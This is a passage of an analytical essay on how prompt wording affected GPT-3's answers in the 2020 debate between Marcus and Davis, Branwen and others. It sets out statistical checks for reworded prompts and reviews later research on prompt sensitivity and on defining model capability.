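Branwen was right that rhyme was a real limit of GPT-3, since no reported prompt made it rhyme fluently. The input format was probably the main cause, but fixing it would have required OpenAI to train the model differently. Branwen was too pessimistic about later models, however. Claude 3.5 Haiku also reads tokens and can rhyme, so the limit does not apply to token-based models in general.

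The failures that remained after users had fixed the format are stronger evidence for the critics. In Mitchell's last puzzle with repeated letters, the prompt showed GPT-3 every letter and included three solved examples, but GPT-3 didn't give the expected answer in any of five tries.

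## Whether a reworded prompt gives away the answer

Deleting the extra space from the jury prompt corrected GPT-3's answer without adding any information about juries. Most repairs in the 2020 dispute added an introduction, a warning, some solved examples, a list of possible answers or similar material, so a critic could fairly ask how much of the right answer came from the tester rather than GPT-3.

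A new prompt can help in four ways, and each needs its own check.

| How the new prompt can help | How to check |
|---|---|
| It contains the fact that the question asks for | Ask about facts that appear nowhere in the prompt |
| It leaves only a few possible answers | Compare the score with guessing, swap the order of the options, and include questions with the opposite answer |
| It warns that some questions are tricks | Ask ordinary questions under the same warning |
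| The tester kept it because it happened to work | Try it on new questions, and report the wordings that failed |

The easiest giveaway to spot is a fact stated in the prompt. Freethink missed one when it credited GPT-3 with knowing who won the 1995 World Series, which Lacker's prompt stated. Warnings are harder to judge because they can affect an answer without containing any part of it. In the Stephen Hawking transcript, from the LessWrong discussion *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, the introduction included a warning that the questions were sometimes "silly". GPT-3 then had Hawking call the questions about the anvil and the acid silly, and accuse the questioner of trying to trick him. The warning clearly influenced these replies, but it didn't contain the fact that an anvil crushes a foot, and it didn't stop GPT-3 from counting eight cookies on three plates.

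A tester also has to check that rewording the prompt hasn't changed the question. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when Sabeti asked for the single best color. When he asked for the most common favorite color, it answered "Blue". Only the second question has a factual answer, so the reply "Blue" doesn't show that "yo be real" was a mistake.

### The grape juice repair

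In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis printed the full text of one reworded prompt that succeeded. It began with an introduction to a set of questions about mixtures, in which "some of the actions have serious consequences, while others are perfectly fine". The grape juice story followed, unchanged, as question 1, with two options: (a) that the mixture is dangerous and (b) that it is safe. The prompt ended with the words "The correct answer is:", and GPT-3 chose (b).

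This prompt doesn't include the fact that grape juice is safe, but random guessing would still produce the right answer half the time. The introduction raises the possibility of a harmless mixture, while the original story contained only ominous details. The right answer also came last, and GPT-3 had named the last object in all five of Lacker's weight questions, so the answer's position alone might explain the success.

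The obvious control, the same prompt with bleach, is missing. Marcus and Davis tested bleach only in the story version. Their log of 157 tests doesn't include the two-option prompt, so readers can't tell which settings produced the right answer or how many other wordings failed first.

If GPT-3 had also called bleach safe, its answer about grape juice would be worthless as evidence. Testing each drink with the options in both orders takes only four prompts and exposes the simplest ways of getting the right answer by accident.

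| Rule for answering | Grape juice, "safe" last | Grape juice, "safe" first | Bleach, "safe" last | Bleach, "safe" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the last option | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Always pick "safe" | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Always pick "dangerous" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Judge the drink | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The first three rules get two out of four right, and random guessing gets all four right once in 16 tries. More substances would make the test stricter. With three harmless and three dangerous substances and one prompt for each, guessing gets all six right once in 64 tries.

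### Choosing a wording after seeing the answers

Marcus and Davis complained that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wordings will produce the right answer, not that their reworded prompt gave GPT-3 a hint. This is a practical problem for users. It also weakens the evidence from reworded prompts, because a tester who already knows that grape juice is safe can keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gives that answer.

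Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model only guesses. If a tester tries $k$ unrelated wordings, the probability of at least one right answer is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

With five wordings this is $1 - 1/32$, or about 97%. A critic who tries five wordings in search of a wrong answer has the same chance of finding one. In practice, the answers to different wordings are rarely independent, because a model that leans towards "safe" under one wording will probably do so under others. Even so, a single success is weak evidence if nobody knows how many attempts came before it.

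Adding questions doesn't fully solve the problem if the tester still picks the best of many wordings. A guesser gets at least eight out of ten two-way questions right about 5.5% of the time. Among 20 unrelated wordings, at least one will reach eight with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{20} \approx 0.68$$

Ten new questions would expose the luck. Under the winning wording, a guesser would be back to about five right answers.

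The objection is therefore a good reason not to infer understanding from one reworded success. Marcus and Davis went further and concluded that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. They mocked the optimist who takes any hint of success to mean that "there must be a pony in here somewhere", but they didn't run the comparison that could have shown whether GPT-3 had some understanding. One more prompt, with bleach, would have been informative whatever GPT-3 answered.

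### The same checks on the nonsense prompts

The prompts Cammarata and Sabeti wrote for nonsense questions gave GPT-3 more help than the grape juice repair did. They included the exact words for rejecting a question, a warning that some questions would be nonsense, and examples. Two of Sabeti's example questions came from *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, one of them slightly altered. If Sabeti had asked GPT-3 those two questions, its rejections would have shown only that it could copy the examples in its prompt.

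He asked 15 other nonsense questions, including a version of Lacker's question about a foot's eyes, which was not among the examples. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15, a result that copying can't explain.

The warning can't explain them either, because a general expectation of nonsense should make GPT-3 reject more sensible questions as well as more nonsense ones. In the main test, GPT-3 rejected 21 of 51 questions, including 14 of the 15 nonsense questions. If it had rejected 21 questions at random, they would have included at least 14 of the nonsense questions only about once in 900,000 tries. So GPT-3 was responding to something in the questions themselves, although this was partly their resemblance to the examples, as the sensible questions about Hawaiian rainbows showed.

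Sabeti's test is weaker on the choice of prompt, because he changed his examples after GPT-3 rejected the question about hard drives and then counted that question as a success. A stricter tester would have kept the improved prompt but left that question out of the results. Counting it affects only one result in 51, but the practice would matter far more in a test where the tester revised the prompt after every mistake.

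### Reynolds and McDonell on locating a task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, made the best case for the defenders of rewording. They argued that the examples in a prompt often help GPT-3 find a task it has already learned, rather than teach it anything new. Nobody can learn French from ten translated sentences, so if GPT-3 translates an eleventh correctly, its vocabulary and grammar must have come from training.

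To test this, they asked whether translation needed examples. They compared OpenAI's style of prompt with a bare one that put "French:" before the original sentence and "English:" where the translation should go. They also tried a third prompt, in which a "masterful French translator" flawlessly translates the phrase. The scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. Both models tested were smaller versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

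| Prompt | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's style, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's style, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Bare labels, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Bare labels, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's published score, 64 examples | 36.4 | 38.3 |

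With the larger model, the bare labels scored more than 14 points higher than OpenAI's style of prompt without examples, and also beat that style with ten examples. The labels can't have given away the answers, since the word "English" contains no information about what a particular French sentence means.

The evidence that examples are unnecessary is less convincing. For the smaller model, the bare labels did slightly worse than ten examples in OpenAI's style. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples were the highest for both models. In the rerun of OpenAI's method, the larger model scored 24.1 with one example, compared with the 31.4 that OpenAI had reported. Part of the bare labels' advantage may therefore come from a weak rerun.

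Adding a single example to the bare prompt made both models perform worse, apparently because they continued the prompt as a story. Reynolds and McDonell also found that in many failures without examples, GPT-3 had written another French sentence or a row of blanks for a student to fill in, rather than a bad translation.

This suggests splitting a score into two parts. Let $q$ be the probability that the model attempts the intended task, and $a$ the probability that it succeeds when it does. Its success rate is then

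$$P = q \times a$$

If a model attempts a task only half the time ($q = 50\%$) and is right in 60% of its attempts ($a = 60\%$), its success rate is 30%. A clearer prompt that raises $q$ to 95% brings the success rate to 57% without making the model better at the task, while a hint raises $a$. Reynolds and McDonell recommended reporting scores both with and without the cases where the model never attempted the task, which would let readers see which of the two had changed. They expected the scores for 0 and 64 examples to be similar without those cases, but they didn't test this.

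The grape juice repair probably changed both parts. Asking whether the mixture is dangerous made it clear that the task was to assess the drink, not to finish a story, which raises $q$. Offering two options raised the score that guessing alone can reach. But options don't always make a question easier. Reynolds and McDonell pointed out that a multiple-choice format forces GPT-3 to answer in its first token, before it can work through the problem. They also observed that GPT-3 was much better at identifying a bizarre passage than at writing one without mistakes. GPT-3 might therefore correctly label grape juice as safe and still write a bad ending to the story.

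### A question that was hard to repair

Rewording didn't always help. In early 2022, after getting a text from a "wrong number" scammer, a LessWrong user looked for a question that would expose a bot and described it in *A one-question Turing test for GPT-3*. The question was what food you would use to prop a book open, and why. The user's partner had suggested a banana, which is heavy enough to hold the pages, too curved to roll away, and clean to handle. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI, tried the question on GPT-3 with three different prompts.

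With the question alone, GPT-3 suggested a banana because "It is very brown", and a lollipop because it is sweet and sour. Campbell then presented the question as part of a chat between friends, and GPT-3 suggested chicken because it is cheap, and cinnamon because it brings back memories. Her last prompt described a party where friends ask each other silly questions, and included a sensible answer about escaping from prison. This worked somewhat better, as three of the six replies named a banana and gave a relevant reason, such as its length. Another named a carrot because it would make the book taste good, and the word "silly" may have encouraged replies like that.

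The user thought GPT-3 was almost completely unable to explain why a banana would work, and someone else suggested that bananas come up so often only because they are a standard food in jokes. That is a good reason to score the explanation separately from the food, since GPT-3 is less likely to give a relevant reason by chance than to guess "banana".

A commenter got a good answer on the first and only try with a much longer prompt. The prompt described an experiment in which the commenter tested the common sense of a friend and GPT-3 with weird questions. The first question was which furniture to burn if the heater broke in winter. The friend would start with chair legs because solid wood wouldn't produce toxic fumes, while "GPT-3" would burn the couch because it would give the most heat. The commenter seems to have written both answers, so the couch answer is not evidence of how GPT-3 would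 have responded.

When the prompt reached the book, the real GPT-3 had to write both answers. The friend's answer was a can of food, because it is heavy and has a flat bottom. The answer for "GPT-3" was a book, for the same reason. After the commenter changed "food" to "fruit", the friend's answer was an apple, because of its size and weight, and the answer for "GPT-3" was a grape, because of its flat surface.

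The chair-legs example doesn't give away the answer about the can, but it does show that a good answer depends on an object's physical properties. The prompt also contrasted a sensible friend with a foolish AI, and GPT-3 continued the contrast. The commenter tentatively concluded that GPT-3 had understood the question. The friend's answers support this, though only two were successful. Another commenter objected that the new prompt had changed several things at once. In this commenter's view, the longer prompt gave GPT-3 more computation, and its examples showed the form of a good answer, whereas the original question had tested whether GPT-3 could work out that form for itself.

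A simpler change to the prompt avoids most of these objections. One user replaced "and why" with "and why would that work", and GPT-3 answered that the weight of a can would keep the pages open. When asked for a fruit in the same way, it chose a banana because its curved shape would hold the book open. The new wording names no food and gives no example, and only makes clear that the reason should explain how the food would hold the book open. But the user reported only "some good answers", so we don't know how many bad ones there were.

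### Testing prompts with the question removed

The forum tests used few questions and usually changed several parts of the prompt at once. In 2021 and 2022, researchers ran larger studies that changed one part at a time.

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021), Li, Kuncoro and colleagues measured how much the answer options alone reveal about the correct answer. They gave DeepMind's Gopher four multiple-choice tests of common sense. They scored each option using the probabilities Gopher assigned to its tokens, and counted the highest-scoring option as Gopher's answer. They then repeated the scoring without the question.

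| Test | Guessing | Options only | Question and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: how a short description continues | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA: how to do an everyday task | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa: how people feel and react | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande: whom or what a pronoun refers to | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

On PIQA, Gopher scored 30.5 points above chance, but it could get 23.2 of those points from the answer options alone, so many of the wrong options must have been less plausible as text. On WinoGrande, the options alone were almost useless, so Gopher's score of 71.1% is much better evidence that it used the sentence. Larger models were also better at picking the right answer from the options alone. On HellaSwag, the score without the question rose from 25.8% for the smallest model to 57.0% for Gopher. Li and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper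 had left out the comparison with options-only scores.

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues used a similar control for prompts with examples. They gave GPT-3 film reviews labelled positive or negative, and typed "N/A" in place of the next review. Neither label should be more likely for a missing review, but in one case GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. Reordering the same four examples could raise the accuracy of a smaller GPT-3 model from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

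Their correction divides the probability of each answer by the probability it gets when the question is missing:

$$\text{choose the answer } i \text{ with the largest } \frac{p_i(\text{question})}{p_i(\text{N/A})}$$

Made-up probabilities can show how the correction could have worked on the grape juice prompt. Suppose GPT-3 gives "safe" a probability of 60% when the prompt names no drink, 75% for grape juice and 55% for bleach. Without the correction, it calls both drinks safe. The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability when no drink is named. For bleach, the corrected scores are $0.55/0.60 \approx 0.92$ for "safe" and $0.45/0.40 \approx 1.13$ for "dangerous", so the answer changes to "dangerous". For grape juice, they are 1.25 and about 0.63, so the answer stays "safe". A biased prompt can therefore make a model look less able than it is, as well as more able. On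 the tasks Zhao and colleagues tested, the correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

### Studies of prompt choice, instructions and labels

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out that researchers who claimed success with a handful of examples had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. They tried choosing prompts with only the handful, for instance by checking whether the model could predict each example's answer from the others. On average, this did only slightly better than choosing a prompt at random, and much worse than choosing one with a large separate set of labelled examples.

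Five examples can't reliably separate a prompt that is right 50% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, because the first prompt's score on five examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 5} \approx 0.22$. Marcus and Davis's complaint that users can't know in advance which wording will work was therefore correct for people with little data. Someone with plenty of labelled questions can find a good prompt, but should then measure its accuracy on questions not used to choose it.

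Li and colleagues compared different ways of formatting the questions and scoring the options on a version of the model with about seven billion parameters. The difference between the worst and best choices was 19.7 points on HellaSwag and 16.2 on PIQA, but only 2.3 on WinoGrande. They recommended searching for good choices and reporting how much the results vary. But a search that uses the same questions as the final score will make the model look better than it is.

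*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested whether models follow the meaning of an instruction. The researchers wrote more than 30 prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, including sensible, irrelevant and misleading ones. One irrelevant prompt was about boiling bonito flakes for stock. Models often learned the task from a few examples just as quickly with the irrelevant or misleading prompts as with the sensible ones. In most of these experiments the models' parameters were updated on the examples, so they are a poor match for the 2020 tests, but the researchers reported a similar pattern for the full-sized GPT-3.

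Given this result, defenders can't assume that an instruction worked because GPT-3 understood it, and critics can't assume that it gave away the answer, since an irrelevant sentence might have worked just as well. Replacing the warning in the grape juice prompt with a sentence about stock, while keeping the two options, would have shown whether the warning mattered.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. It mattered more that the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. This strongly supports Reynolds and McDonell, because random labels can't teach a model which reviews are positive.

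The finding may not apply to Sabeti's prompt. "Positive" and "negative" already have meanings that fit the task, while "yo be real" is an unusual label for nonsense. GPT-3 also rejected ordinary questions that resembled his nonsense examples, so its replies depended partly on which examples had that label. Shuffling the replies among his examples would have tested this directly. A 2023 report from Google researchers also limits the finding, because it showed that large models often follow reversed labels, which small models mostly ignore.

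### Prompt sensitivity in 2025 and 2026

Current models need fewer cues that a prompt is a question, but its wording still affects their answers. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put each of a set of difficult science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times. Adding "please" helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the researchers found it hard to predict which. These differences largely cancelled out across the whole set, but Marcus and Davis's complaint still applied to individual questions in 2025.

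Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are marked. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* Scores varied a lot under rigid answer matching or when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed options. They varied much less when another language model judged the answers, because it accepted correct answers in unexpected words. The 2020 tests mostly relied on people to mark the answers, so rigid matching can't explain those failures.

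Warning models that a problem may be flawed can still make them solve fewer valid problems. Yang and Wang found this in most of the models they asked to name the defect in impossible engineering problems. If the test had included only impossible problems, the new prompt would have looked like a pure improvement.

### A fair test of a reworded prompt

A test of the grape juice repair that avoids these problems would not be expensive.

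1. The tester writes three wordings and fixes them, along with the settings, before seeing any test questions.
2. Somebody else writes 20 harmless and 20 dangerous mixtures that don't appear in the prompts or in published tests.
3. In half of the questions of each kind, "safe" comes first.
4. The tester runs every question with every wording, and once more with "N/A" in place of the mixture.
5. The report gives the results for all three wordings, with separate scores for harmless and dangerous mixtures.

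A guesser would get 28 or more of the 40 questions right only 0.8% of the time. Even if the tester picked the best score from the three wordings, the chance of reaching 28 by guessing would be at most 2.5%.

Publishing the scores for every wording would help test both sides' claims. The average score across the three wordings would estimate what a user can expect from a reasonable first attempt, which was Marcus and Davis's concern. Sabeti's claim was about what GPT-3 can do with a good prompt, which could be measured by scoring the best wording on a second set of new questions.

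## What sampled text can show about capability

Arram Sabeti remarked that a tester can prove GPT-3 can do something but never that it can't. Gwern Branwen made the point more generally, arguing that samples of a model's text can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A bad answer might come from a poorly written prompt, too few examples or unsuitable settings. Branwen therefore thought testers should ask whether any prompt works, and that the failure of a particular prompt shows very little about what the model can do.

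Branwen compared GPT-3 to a child taking an IQ test. Psychologists who give these tests first build rapport and check whether the child is angry, frightened or struggling with the language. A child can easily fail on purpose but is very unlikely to get a top score by accident, so a low score from a child who dislikes the tester is weak evidence of low ability. Branwen also compared GPT-3 to people answering surveys, a few of whom always agree with absurd claims. About 4% may agree that lizard people rule the earth, and some report having had a fatal heart attack. These respondents may be bored, careless or joking, and nobody concludes from their answers that they can't think.

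The comparison with a child taking a test works when the test is long and has open questions, but a child can easily get a single two-option question right by accident. The comparison with a survey respondent works best for rare mistakes. GPT-3's mistakes were not rare on Marcus and Davis's stories, which they had chosen to be difficult. It fell short in 52 of 75 runs at the more random settings. Anyone who doubts a survey respondent can also look for signs of thought in the rest of that person's life, but with GPT-3 they could only look at more text.

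### The best prompt and the typical prompt

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis anticipated an optimist's defence that GPT-3 must have the necessary knowledge because some wording produces the right answer, and that other wordings merely confuse it. They replied that GPT-3 handled grammar perfectly well and that its problem was with meaning.

Marcus and Davis's practical argument doesn't depend on that reply. Someone who asks GPT-3 about mixing drinks or moving furniture usually doesn't know the answer, so if two wordings produce different advice, they can't tell which to trust. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "might get your math problem right, but it might not", and that people shouldn't rely on it.

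The two sides were measuring different things. Let $s(w)$ be the chance that GPT-3 succeeds with wording $w$, and let $u(w)$ be the share of users who would choose that wording. Branwen's question is about the first of these quantities and Marcus and Davis's is about the second:

$$\max_w s(w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_w u(w)\,s(w)$$

Suppose a prompt has ten equally popular wordings, one of which always works while the other nine each work 10% of the time. The average user then succeeds 19% of the time. Branwen could truthfully say that GPT-3 has the ability, even though Marcus and Davis would also be right to say that nobody should count on it.

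Each side also made claims that its own evidence couldn't support. Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 had no sense of how words relate to the world. That claim covers every possible wording of a prompt, but for most stories they had tried only one or two. Branwen often blamed published failures on the tester. That may be a fair way to judge the model, but a customer who asks a reasonable question can still get bad advice.

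### Whether anyone could show that GPT-3 lacked an ability

Branwen's principle makes claims of ability unfalsifiable, rather than claims of inability. One good prompt would refute the claim that no prompt makes GPT-3 rhyme fluently. But no failure can refute the claim that some prompt would, because there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a defender can always suggest one that nobody has tried. Taken literally, the principle also makes abilities too easy to establish, because a prompt can reveal the answer.

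Branwen accepted that GPT-3 lacked some abilities, such as rhyming fluently. Branwen's rule of thumb was to consider a claim such as "language models will never solve X" only after ruling out four common causes of failure: a short context window, a bad prompt, byte-pair encoding and random sampling.

Branwen found good evidence of inability when testing GPT-3 on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. GPT-3 gave the two possible answers, 0 and 1, probabilities of almost exactly 50% each, however many examples Branwen added. A few wrong answers would have been weaker evidence, because a model that partly understands the task can still pick the wrong token, but it should at least give the right answer a higher probability.

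### How much a failure should change a tester's mind

A tester can have good reason to believe that a model lacks an ability without being able to prove it. Suppose a model that has the ability fails a bare prompt 60% of the time, and a model without it fails 95% of the time. A tester who starts out undecided, and then sees one failure, should update as follows:

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.39$$

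The same calculation works for other results.

| Result | Probability that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 50% |
| One failure | 39% |
| One success | 89% |
| One success and four failures | 56% |
| Ten independent failures | 1% |

With these numbers, Branwen was right that a success is much stronger evidence than a failure, since one success outweighs four failures. But failures still count, and ten independent ones would be nearly conclusive evidence that the model lacks the capability.

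A success is no longer stronger evidence than a failure when a model can easily succeed by luck. On a question with two options, a model without the ability is right half the time. Suppose a model with the ability is right 90% of the time, and the model being tested is initially 50% likely to have it. One success then raises that probability only to 64%, while one failure lowers it to 17%. So when GPT-3 called the grape juice mixture safe in Marcus and Davis's two-option prompt, its right answer was weaker evidence than a wrong one would have been.

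The figure of 1% after ten failures assumes that the failures are independent, and in real tests they rarely are. Suppose that a model with the ability always writes the wrong kind of text with half of all wordings, and fails in 20% of runs with the other half. It then fails 60% of the time overall. Suppose also that a model without the ability always succeeds with the 5% of wordings that give the answer away, and always fails with the rest. Ten failures with the same wording would then leave a 34% chance that the model has the ability, only a little lower than after one failure. The tester would need failures with ten unrelated wordings to get down to 1%.

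Unrelated wordings of a prompt are hard to write. Marcus and Davis's four eclipse stories all required the same kind of geometry, so if GPT-3 failed on one, it would probably fail on the others. One person's rewordings also tend to reflect that person's habits, so it helps to have someone else write some of them.

The 60% in the example is made up, and the disagreement in 2020 was over what this number should be. Branwen believed that even an able model would almost always fail a badly written prompt, so a failure on that prompt would be almost no evidence that the model lacked the ability. Marcus and Davis assumed that an able model would usually cope with ordinary English, which would make even two or three failures serious evidence. Neither side could measure the number directly, because that would have required a model that everyone agreed had the ability.

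### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a person knows, from performance, what they do with that knowledge. A native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply this distinction when a machine makes a mistake that no person would.

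Firestone, a psychologist, described how the distinction changed research on infants. Babies drop their favourite toys without apparent concern about gravity, which might mean that they don't expect objects to fall or only that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers found that babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float without support than at objects resting on a surface. The babies did expect objects to fall, but judging them by how they handled toys had required hand control that they lacked.

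Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim picked up some signs and short phrases but never learned its grammar. Firestone thought this made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Most of Firestone's examples of machines were image classifiers. Some confidently label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, which looks like a bizarre mistake, but they had no option to label the pattern meaningless. When Firestone and a colleague showed such patterns to people and made them choose from the same labels, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

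Kevin Lacker's prompt was a weaker obstacle than the classifier's fixed list of labels, because GPT-3 could still have objected to the question about bonks. Even so, a tester should remove such an obstacle, as Nick Cammarata did, before deciding what GPT-3 could do.

Firestone also discussed a failure that seemed real. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, so a restricted choice of labels couldn't explain the failure, and neither could the other constraints Firestone considered. Similarly, GPT-3 kept failing some of Melanie Mitchell's letter puzzles even after she put spaces between the letters.

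Critics can use this method to support a claim that a model can't do something, but they have to know which obstacles to remove, and some, such as a space at the end of a prompt, are easy to miss. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the extra demands of a task can hide what a language model can do.

### Whether GPT had a fixed set of skills

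The word "competence" suggests that a model has some stable knowledge behind its uneven answers. The blogger nostalgebraist, writing as nost (2021), questioned this in *larger language models may disappoint you*. A student who gets half the questions right on a math test has usually learned half the material. A language model might instead fail at random on questions it can solve, or answer differently because a question says "find X" rather than "solve for X". It might also imitate a student who makes mistakes, and repeat an early mistake because that student would.

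After reading tens of thousands of samples, nost saw no "single, stable trove of skills" behind them. A model would get a fact right, then wrong, then right again. In nost's view, larger models went longer without a mistake, but their mistakes made no more sense than those of smaller models. This was a personal impression, based largely on a blog bot that used models much smaller than GPT-3. When publishing the draft in November 2021, nost added a note no longer fully endorsing all of its claims.

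Repeated runs can test part of the idea. If GPT-3 could handle certain stories and no others, it should succeed on the same stories each time. In Marcus and Davis's log, GPT-3 succeeded at least once on 67% of the stories it ran at both settings, and both times on 24%. A fixed set of manageable stories would have given about 60% and 31%, and independent chance on each run about 72% and 18%. The real figures fall roughly halfway between, although the change of settings probably caused some of the disagreement between runs.

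If nost was right, Branwen's principle needs a small correction. One good answer would prove that GPT-3 can produce such an answer, but not that it has lasting knowledge that the other prompts did not elicit.

### Definitions of a capability

Researchers have since tried to define what it means for a model to have a capability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the distinction between competence and performance to ask how to compare a language model's capacities fairly with human ones. On this approach, whether a model has a capacity depends on what is inside the model, and its answers are only evidence.

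Other definitions refer only to behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average score is significantly above a baseline and survives small changes to the questions and prompts. It also distinguishes a latent capability, which prompting or steering can bring out, from an absent one, which the model can gain only through training. On the grape juice question, GPT-3 would fail the test for a present capability, as Marcus and Davis would have expected. Branwen could still have argued that the capability was latent.

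*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the probability that a model solves a given problem. A problem is practically impossible for the model if that probability is below a threshold close to zero, and the model solves it reliably if the probability is above a higher threshold. The model solves problems in between only some of the time. This definition allows for the middle ground that people arguing about GPT-3 often ignored, but somebody still has to choose the higher threshold. A 31% success rate might be excellent for proposing ideas that an expert will check but useless for giving medical advice.

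Both behavioural definitions need results from many tries or many prompts. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) argues that one failed question is not enough for a diagnosis, because the failure may come from a random slip, an ambiguous question or a marking error. The paper therefore looks for a consistent pattern across similar questions.

Claims about how people would perform on the same task also need evidence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", a bias in which people judge a machine against an inflated idea of human ability. Marcus and Davis, for example, didn't ask any people to continue the stories they gave GPT-3.

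### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that measures success by both Branwen's standard and Marcus and Davis's. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about pictures. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image.

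The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models. From these runs, they estimated how often a model would succeed at least once in 16 tries at a family of questions (four tries per question), and how often it would succeed in all 16.

| Model | One try | At least once in 16 tries | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
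| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The first five models in the table had the best consistency scores, averaging 85.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the worst, but someone who looked only at the middle column would conclude that it was almost as good as the others.

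Kelly and colleagues infer from the middle column that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. That column is weak evidence, because a model needs to succeed only once in 16 tries. A model that guessed correctly a quarter of the time would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. The tries also cover four different questions, so a model can pass even if it gets one of them wrong every time.

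GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and all four times on 97.5%. Trying again hardly ever helped, so most of its failures came from questions it consistently got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions with mixed results.

These results also show that tries are far from independent. The five best models averaged almost 97% on a single try. If tries were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time, but they did so 85.8% of the time because their failures were concentrated on a few questions. When one of the top 12 models had any failure in a family, it usually answered the other three questions correctly in every run (61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model). In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the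 18 models failed the same variant.

In 2026, a small change to a question can therefore still make a model fail consistently, and users can't easily predict which changes will. Marcus and Davis's complaint still applies in this respect, though current models fail much less often than GPT-3 did. Some changes in the new test alter the correct answer as well as the wording, so a model may fail because the changed question is slightly harder.

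Kelly and colleagues selected for failure, much as Marcus and Davis had. They kept a question only if at least one of a small group of earlier models got it wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Unlike Marcus and Davis, they documented the selection in detail. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released 16 of the 18 models in the final comparison after the researchers had finished collecting the questions.
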